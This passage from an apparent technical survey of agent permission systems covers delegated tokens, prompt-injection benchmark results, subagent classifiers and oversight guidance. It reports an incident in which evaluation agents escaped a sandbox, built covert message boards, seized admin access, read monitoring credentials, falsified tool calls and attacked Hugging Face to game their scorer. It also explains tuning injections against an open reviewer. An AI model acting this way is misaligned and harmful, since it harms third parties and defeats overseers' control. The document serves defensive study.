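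In the running example, a coordinator could receive a token for mailing Ruth and pass it down in three steps:

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls | Expires | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Send mail to Ruth | 3 | 12:10 | 3 |
| Project agent | Send mail to Ruth | 2 | 12:10 | 2 |
| Writer | Send mail to Ruth | 1 | 12:08 | 1 |
| Mailer | Send mail to Ruth | 1 | 12:08 | 0 |

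Suppose the writer reads the issues and follows the planted sentence. If it tries to give the mailer a token for the outsider's address, the handover fails because the resource no longer matches. The handover also fails if the token is for five calls. The mailer can't pass its token on, because it has no handovers left. But the writer can still put false or confidential text into the one mail that Ruth receives.

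The example works because the resource names Ruth. AgentCap checks where a recipient came from when the engine issues a token, but the checks it describes for delegated tokens cover the holder, action, resource and remaining limits. If the resource were as broad as "outgoing mail", a misled mailer might be able to choose another address.

The formula also compares each child with its parent separately. Taken alone, it would let the coordinator give two subagents three calls each, for a total of six. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends its children part of its own budget and can't lend more than it has left. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the rule for children running at the same time:

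b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ what remains of the parent's budget

### What the AgentCap evaluation covered

*AgentCap* reports results on 949 attacked runs from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The researchers wrote the policies from the tools' formats and the task descriptions, and finalized them before the tests.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without AgentCap | Successful attacks, with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
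|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Some of the remaining attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points.

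These benchmarks use a single agent, so the table is evidence for the tokens but not for delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from controlled scenarios in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This confirms that the code follows its rules in those cases, but doesn't show whether agents can finish real work with the authority their parent agents choose to pass on.

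### When narrowing is not enough

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lets a parent agent restrict a child to a subset of the parent's data types, operations and destinations, whereas AgentCap keeps the resource the same. In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a subagent can't continue after the user cancels the task.

In their tests, security depended heavily on the first grant. With a minimal grant, none of 45 attacks on five office workflows succeeded. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside web address to the grant, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The other 15 failed because they relied on revoked grants. The monitor worked correctly throughout, since no child agent had more permissions than its parent. Redpanda's proxy has the same weakness when the data owner's policy is too broad.

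An agent with a correct grant can also leak a secret by writing to a destination that outsiders can see. In a test with longer conversations, 9 of 45 attacked workflows leaked, all of them in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores content can prevent this. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret, because the two differ only in content. In a related test, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped the leaks, but agents then completed only 20% of the harmless tasks.

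Narrowing can also leave the last agent with too little authority. Xu and colleagues compared two defences on their office tasks. In the first, each agent passed down a policy that it could narrow but not widen. In the second, a monitor outside the chain checked every call against a policy derived from the user's original request. The first defence stopped every reserved action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and cut completion by up to 36.3 points. Delegating agents couldn't predict what later agents would need, so they removed too much authority.

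Checking against the original request blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, but it didn't stop every reserved action, and it relies on a model to turn the request into a policy. The researchers automatically approved every call that the monitor held for confirmation, so a real user might have stopped some of the remaining violations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches by narrowing authority at each handoff and checking again at every privileged action. MasDrift's results suggest that agents should remove only the authority they clearly know to be unnecessary and leave the rest to the final check.

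### Claude Code's checks on subagents

Claude Code doesn't narrow a subagent's authority in this way. In auto mode, it applies the same rules to each of the subagent's actions as to the parent's. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes two additional checks, one before the subagent starts and one after it finishes.

Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews its task and can refuse it. This is the best time to catch an instruction the user never gave, because the classifier can still tell what the user requested from what the parent agent chose. If the parent tells a subagent to mail Ruth and an outsider, the classifier can compare that with the user's message, which names only Ruth.

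When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report, in case something the subagent read misled it. The classifier can't block the report at this stage. If it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a security warning to the top of the report before delivering it. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note that the parent should verify the work.

Suppose a subagent reads the issues and reports that project rules require sending a copy to the outsider. The parent receives the claim and the warning, and may still treat the claim as true. If it then tries to mail the outsider, the classifier can still block the call, unless a permission rule already allows it. But if the report only misstates a bug, the parent can repeat the error to the user without making a call that any check would block.

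Withholding suspicious reports would be stricter, but each false alarm would waste all of the subagent's work, and withholding a report wouldn't undo anything the subagent had already done. Other designs reduce the danger without withholding the whole report. The Observer in the pipeline experiment deletes the suspicious claim and passes on the remaining text, while APPA limits a child agent's answer to values such as numbers and choices from a list.

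AgentCap's fixed check can guarantee that a child agent has no more authority than its parent, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the task. Claude Code's classifier can take the user's wishes into account at delegation, but it can be wrong. Anthropic's March evaluation doesn't give separate error rates for the checks at delegation and return.

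## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: when a component inside the boundary fails

Most of the designs described so far assume that agents can't tamper with or bypass the software that limits them. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in an internal test reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI published a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

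### The intended design

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line, and controlled the container's network access separately.

Programs often need software packages, which developers usually download from public sites. To keep containers from contacting those sites directly, OpenAI hosted a shared package service, the commercial product Artifactory, inside its research environment. Containers requested packages from the service, which could fetch them from the internet. OpenAI also intended most agents to work without contact with agents in other runs. The agents under evaluation used the package service to get past these controls.

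### A trusted component that nobody had treated as one

The package service's main job was to supply software, but it also helped enforce the guarantees that agents couldn't reach the internet and that separate runs couldn't influence each other. Both guarantees depended on the service, so it was part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for each.

OpenAI's block on direct outbound connections worked, but the service had internet access that the containers lacked. Like Hardy's compiler, the service acted for users with less authority than it had. The block could keep agents off the internet only if the service used its access solely to fetch approved packages. A general-purpose commercial product is also presumably far too large to verify as Anderson required.

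The separation between runs was even weaker. Many runs used the same copy of the service and, until July, the same credentials. Wijk and colleagues understand that the product isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could also write to the service, and they used it as a message board. According to OpenAI, the original board required only the credentials that the agents already had for installing packages, not a vulnerability. Fixing bugs would therefore not have been enough to keep runs separate, because the separation could fail even when the service worked as designed.

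Messages remained after the runs that produced them ended, so an agent could start with what other agents had discovered. A limit on each run doesn't limit what many runs can achieve together, just as Redpanda's cap on each call doesn't limit the total an agent can read.

### Attacks on the enforcement layer

The agents gained administrator control of the package service in late June and again in July. On 19 July they also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The alert that started OpenAI's response had come less than three hours earlier. If the agents had obtained those credentials before the alert and used them against the sensors, it might never have come.

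The agents interfered with records too. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7% contained some falsified tool calls, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be accurate, because an intact log can contain a false answer from a tool. Keeping logs out of the agent's reach is therefore not enough if they depend on reports from software the agent can alter.

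### From the first signs to the shutdown

OpenAI could stop its own evaluations at any time. Its staff had several reasons to consider doing so before the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
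| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
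| 19–20 July | A new alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | Responders began stopping ExploitGym on the 19th and had blocked all new runs by the 20th |

On 27 June, the responders knew much of what the agents were doing but did not judge that it called for a shutdown. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like part of the test.

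The response on 5 July dealt with a compromised server. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, which other staff had already seen, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Their repairs removed the known route and happened to erase the board. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and soon built another board.

OpenAI could stop the evaluations, but doing so played no known part in ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, six days before OpenAI began its shutdown.

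None of the agents alerted a human either, and the reviewers found only three to six cases in the transcripts in which an agent considered doing so.

With the approval gates in earlier sections, a held call doesn't run if nobody answers. An evaluation, by contrast, keeps running until somebody decides to stop it, so a person who is unsure or has only part of the information leaves it running.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". California has since sued the company. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report citing NBC News, says the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents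 in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. The state's allegations have not been established.

### What OpenAI changed

During the shutdown, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research containers. It required them to run inside small virtual machines, which isolate code from the host computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. It also blocked their access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

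Its longer-term plan relies on overlapping, independent controls. High-risk code gets separate layers of network isolation in the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, with further controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

The word "independent" matters here. Suppose two layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both also depend on a shared service whose failure, with probability q, opens a way past them. If the three failures are otherwise independent, the chance of a breach is

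q + (1 − q)p₁p₂

If two layers fail independently, each 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both also depend on a shared service that fails 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 1.01%, roughly the same as for a single layer without that service. These figures are optimistic for real agents, which search for weaknesses and can share what they find. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI also plans to train its models to report broken tasks or stop safely instead of looking for another way to finish.

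OpenAI also changed the rules for stopping a run. Monitors now read the model's chain of thought in many more training runs and evaluations, and page staff about serious problems. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, a run could continue despite that uncertainty. The company is also specifying who can stop a run or approve a restart, and is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

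On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite a block on internet access. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the failed shutdown caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

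Detection was far faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to the shutdown. But stopping the run still took much longer than 30 minutes, because people again had to decide what an alert meant. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

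### What the independent review found

Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seemed to be looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them, in order to trick the scorer, because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

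Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although nobody with authority over the test had approved the attack.

After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The reviewers counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that posted keys. As with the compromised Validator's tokens, a valid signature could show which agent had sent an instruction but not whether that agent was authorized to give it.

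The review has limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found that its analysis was often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The review supports the account of what the agents did, but it didn't assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

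### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI switched off several protections for these evaluations because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the system prompts used in OpenAI's products, or Auto-review, the second model that approves or rejects Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered other work but not these runs, which was a failure of complete mediation.

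OpenAI claims its production safeguards would have flagged the conduct as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in Codex cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

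These claims are retrospective, and they come from the company whose safeguards are in question. OpenAI says it used lessons from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident afterwards is an easier test than catching a new one. It doesn't report how many runs it tested with Auto-review or the false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

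Another problem with the claim about Auto-review is that in Codex it reviews only actions that need extra permissions, whereas the agents in July started from a service they already had permission to use. OpenAI doesn't say whether Auto-review was given every action in its experiment or only those it would normally review. Flagging an action also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. The monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, and the run continued. Auto-review has the advantage that its denial blocks the action without waiting for a person.

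### How far the evidence applies to ordinary deployments

The incident can't show how often a customer's coding agent would behave this way. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. They had unusually large reasoning budgets, and their task was to break into software. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

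However, agents began misusing the package service before these evaluations, even without being assigned a hacking task. In May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file.

The evidence about the package service applies more widely than the evidence about the agents' behaviour. Millstone and colleagues already assume that a planner may propose any call it can express, so the missing safeguards don't justify a sandbox that depends on the planner's restraint. A company may let agents working for different customers share a package service, build cache or temporary file store. Even if those agents never misbehave, the company can guarantee that their jobs stay separate only if the shared service enforces it.

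## How designers choose the decisions a model may make without a fixed check

All of the designs described so far let the planner make some decisions alone. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran without review, too many for anyone to have approved each one carefully. Designers therefore have to decide which actions the planner may take alone, which go to a learned check, and which are decided by a fixed rule or a person. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that designers or operators make this choice, never the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published it in May with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

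### What designers consider

The agencies advise classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A developer can restore a source file from version control, which is partly why Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without review, but nobody can take back an email that the outsider has read. Undoing a change also requires a record of it, and the agencies recommend requiring a person's approval for any request to delete logs.

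Designers also consider whether an action's effects stay inside the workspace. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and its configured remote repositories. Anthropic gives the example of an agent preparing to post a script on a public snippet service to get help debugging it. Auto mode blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential.

If the agent has read untrusted material, an outsider may have influenced its next proposal. APPA and PerMIT track this in code, while the two coding agents mostly rely on a model to judge whether an action fits the user's request.

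A fixed check also needs facts that code can read. Millstone and colleagues mention a deployment that is within the agent's role but needs approval after working hours. Code can enforce that rule by reading the clock. Other facts are harder to obtain, such as whether a server is in production. Anthropic has Claude Code's classifier treat any server with "prod" in its name as a sensitive target, but that default doesn't cover a production server called "atlas" until somebody adds it to the configuration.

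Finally, interruptions take time and attention. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a team can't stop work every few minutes to authorise a connection to google.com. A refusal that goes back to the agent is less disruptive than a question to a person. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it received. Designers can therefore tolerate more false alarms from a learned check than from a permission prompt.

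### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns some of these considerations into a rule about three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

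The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but because C includes changes of state, it covers destructive actions as well as leaks.

The developer of the assistant that summarises issues for Ruth can keep out untrusted text by loading only issues that colleagues filed, or prevent access to private data by limiting the assistant to a public project. The developer can also let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

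An agent may also change its properties during a session. An attack must go from untrusted text to private data and then to an outside effect, so a change that breaks this path is safe. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

The rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with B and C that reads only material from vetted authors. Even without an attacker, that agent could misunderstand a request and delete a production database. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so a designer who follows it still has to identify irreversible actions.

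Codex and Claude Code normally have all three properties because they read strangers' text, work on private code and run commands. Meta's rule therefore requires that they be supervised, but the supervision may be weak. Meta notes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Meta is also researching whether oversight agents could approve actions. If they did, a learned check would decide the cases in which an agent has all three properties, and Meta's claim that the rule reduces risk deterministically would no longer hold for those cases.

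### Guidance from Google and from governments

Google recommends combining fixed rules with model judgement. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), Díaz, Kern and Olive describe policy engines outside the model that can allow an action, block it or require the user's confirmation. A second layer uses models to recognise attacks and risky plans that the rules don't cover. They consider neither layer sufficient alone, because rules miss context and models can be fooled.

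The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies are more cautious and would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want a person to review actions where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For moderate-stakes actions, they accept approval by several agents, which adds less protection if the agents share a model.

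The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and document the limits it must not cross. Depending on the possible consequences, people may approve each action, monitor the agent and intervene, or let it act without review. The NCSC suggests starting experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, before letting agents run overnight.

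Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on securing AI agents, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) was among those that replied.

Much of the official advice depends on knowing which actions are low-risk, and this can be hard to establish. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for rating automated defensive actions. The safest actions are often those that only advise a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says researchers still have to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. For example, closing an apparently unused network route is safe only if the organisation knows every route its clients use.

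### Five actions under four designs

The table below compares how four designs handle the same actions when nobody has written special rules for them. The two coding agents use their built-in file tools and shell commands with default settings. Redpanda's proxy and APPA's monitor receive calls to tools that somebody has described to them.

| Action | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode | Redpanda's proxy | APPA | Who can undo the effect |
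|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Planner | Planner | Owner's policy | Monitor | Nobody |
| Edit a project file | Planner | Planner | Owner's policy | Monitor | The developer, from version control |
| Install a declared package | Reviewer | Classifier | Outside the proxy | Monitor | The developer, but only in part |
| Mail a new recipient | Reviewer | Classifier | Owner's policy, or an approver | Monitor | Nobody |
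| Delete a remote branch | Reviewer | Classifier | Owner's policy, or an approver | Monitor | Anyone who still has the commits |
| Who can reverse a refusal | The user, by changing the mode or the reviewer's policy | The user, by requesting the exact action, unless a hard-deny rule applies | The data owner | An authority with a mandate | – |

PerMIT would send the new address or the branch name to its gate unless the user had typed it. ACE would take any of these actions only if its program already contained that step.

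The coding agents let the planner decide which files to read, even though nobody can undo a read during a session. A read usually does no harm until the information leaves the machine, so a file's secrecy depends on the later decision about sending mail.

By default, Claude Code's classifier allows the installation of declared packages, which are those the project already lists as requirements. Willison pointed out that this exception gives no protection against a malicious package. Removing the package later doesn't undo anything its installation script has done.

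The branch deletion comes from Anthropic's incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only local branches. APPA's labels alone would not stop the deletion if the agent had read only trusted material, because the labels don't record what the user wanted.

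### Estimating how many dangerous actions get through

If designers leave the last three actions to a reviewer, they need some idea of how many dangerous ones it will approve. Let n be the number of actions reviewed, p the share that are dangerous and r the reviewer's recall. The expected number of misses is

n × p × (1 − r)

In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, whose recall on synthetic overeager actions was 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many of the real requests were dangerous. If 1% were, the expected number of misses is 720 × 0.01 × 0.097, or about 0.7 for every 10,000 actions the agent takes. Other assumptions give other results:

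| Assumed share dangerous | Dangerous requests among 720 | Expected to be denied | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 14.4 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 36 | 32.5 | 3.5 |

The last row is doubtful because the reviewer denied only seven requests in the snapshot. If 36 requests had been dangerous and the reviewer had caught 90.3% of them, it would have denied about 33. Either far fewer than 5% were dangerous, or the reviewer caught a much smaller share than it did in the test. In the second case, at least 29 dangerous requests would have got through instead of 3.5. Someone would have to examine the approved requests to find out which is true.

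The estimate also leaves out the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. If one in 10,000 of those was dangerous, they would add about 0.9 dangerous actions, more than the reviewer misses under the 1% assumption. A more accurate reviewer would not reduce that number.

At 0.7 misses per 10,000 actions, a company whose agents take a million actions a day should still expect about 70 misses a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missed actions do.

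### When severity should force a fixed rule

Multiplying the expected misses by the average loss L gives an expected loss:

n × p × (1 − r) × L

The following figures are invented, but they show how a rare danger can matter more than a common one.

| | Overwriting test data | Deleting the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed actions | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected misses per 10,000 actions | 0.7 | 0.007 |
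| Loss per miss | $100 | $5 million |
| Expected loss per 10,000 actions | $70 | $35,000 |

Suppose a fixed rule requires a person to approve any deletion of the customer database. For every 10,000 actions, the rule interrupts one legitimate job, at a cost of $50, and prevents an expected loss of $35,000. It would be worth having even if such deletions were a hundred times rarer, because the expected loss would still be $350. A similar rule for test data might interrupt 100 legitimate jobs, at a cost of $5,000, to prevent a loss of $70, so the reviewer can handle those deletions instead.

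The average loss understates the case for a rule when the worst losses are severe. If a company can't survive losing its customer database, many months without an incident don't make up for that loss. The reviewer's recall is also an average over many kinds of action, and it may be lower for deleting a database. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

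### An attacker who can try again

These estimates assume that dangerous actions occur at some natural rate and resemble the ones in the test. That is a reasonable starting point for an overeager agent, but an attacker can choose which actions to try and how often.

The Codex reviewer missed 9.8% of synthetic prompt injections across all kinds of attack. If each issue the outsider plants had an independent 9.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be just over 50% after seven issues and about 95% after thirty. The reviewer missed 0.7% of the three kinds of attack it handled best, and at that rate the chance would reach 50% after about 100 issues. Limits on repeated denials don't prevent this, because they count denials within one turn or session and the agent may read each new issue in a new session.

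Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that has succeeded once will probably succeed again. The outsider can search for such a wording on a private copy of Codex, whose reviewer policy is open source, and then plant it in a thousand projects. The reviewer may catch almost none of the attempts that use that wording, whatever its average recall was in the test.

A designer facing an attacker needs to know whether any input can get a forbidden action approved. OpenAI's testers found inputs that misled its reviewer. If a rule allows mail only to listed addresses, no wording can get mail sent to an outsider, provided the list is correct and the agent has no other way to send mail.

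### What fixed rules can't express

Many of the limits people want depend on consent, context or meaning. For the old branches, code could check that a branch had been merged, that its last commit was more than 90 days old and that only the user had worked on it. A branch could pass all three checks even though a colleague needs it for an audit.

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on its context. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety checks. An engineer might deliberately use the same option to restore a service during an outage, so a rule that always forbids it will sometimes be wrong. The user's words also need interpretation. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act.

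A command's effect can be hard to determine from its text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, a rule based on how the command begins checks only the name of the program that runs the script. Anthropic instructs its classifier to consider what the script would do.

Designers can sometimes let code check for consent, for example by requiring the user to type a branch's full name before the agent may delete it. Ordinary code can then compare the typed name with the branch the agent is trying to delete, as PerMIT does with the arguments of sensitive tools. But a user with 40 old branches has to type 40 names, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

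Strict rules also fail when people switch them off. Suppose a rule stops every dangerous action, but some users disable it because it interrupts them too often. If those users face the same dangers as everyone else, the share of dangerous actions that get through equals the share of users who disabled the rule. A reviewer that misses 9.7% of dangerous actions, but that everyone leaves on, gives better protection once more than 9.7% of users disable the rule. An administrator can lock the setting, but people who can't finish their work may move to tools the administrator doesn't control.

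The value of a learned check therefore depends on what people would use without it. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic described this as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### When refusing does harm

Most of the checks described so far refuse when something goes wrong, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. This works if a refusal leaves things as they were, but it may not once a task is under way. Suppose an agent has to replace the password that a service uses to reach its database. The agent revokes the old password, and the reviewer then refuses the command that installs the new one, which leaves the service offline.

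The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, that some functions keep running after a failure, and that it be possible to return to a known-good state. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. These measures are sensible, but halting the agent between the two password commands would also leave the service offline.

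Control engineers have long faced this problem, because withholding commands from an aircraft in flight does not make it safe. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a solution called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, because it performs better than a simple controller that engineers can verify. Decision logic monitors the system and hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

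The decision logic needs to know when recovery is still possible. Let x be the state of the system, such as its position and speed measured from the desired values. If linear equations describe the system well, engineers can calculate a matrix P that defines a recovery region:

xᵀPx ≤ 1

The simple controller can bring the system back from any state in this region without breaking a safety limit. The complex controller may do anything that keeps the system inside the region. If its next command would take the system outside, the simple controller takes over.

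In Simplex, the complex controller is untrusted, because the safety guarantee holds whatever it does. The trusted computing base contains the simple controller, the decision logic, the sensors and the calculation of the safe region. Simplex replaces a bad decision with a safe one, whereas a reference monitor can only refuse it.

The same idea can make the password change safe. The service can recover as long as at least one password works, so a fixed check could prevent the agent from revoking the old password until the service has logged in with the new one. Anyone could then stop the agent at any point without taking the service offline.

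A backup program can also meet a deadline, which a monitor can't enforce by refusing actions. If Ruth must hear about the issues by five o'clock, a fixed program could check at 4:55 whether the assistant has written to her and, if not, send her a list of issue numbers and statuses. The list would be less useful than a good summary, but it would arrive on time and go only to Ruth.

Simplex is harder to apply to agents than to aircraft. Engineers have equations for how an aircraft moves but not for what an arbitrary command will do to a company's computers, so they must define the recovery region partly by judgement. Some actions also make recovery impossible in a single step, such as sending a message to an outsider or deleting a database that has no copy, and these still need a check before they run. Other tasks have no simple substitute for the model, since a fixed program can list bugs,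 for example, but can't fix them.

Calls held for approval also need a safe default, because the approver may not answer in time. Redpanda's proxy refuses a held call when the deadline passes. That default is right for a message to an unfamiliar address but would be wrong for the second half of a password change.
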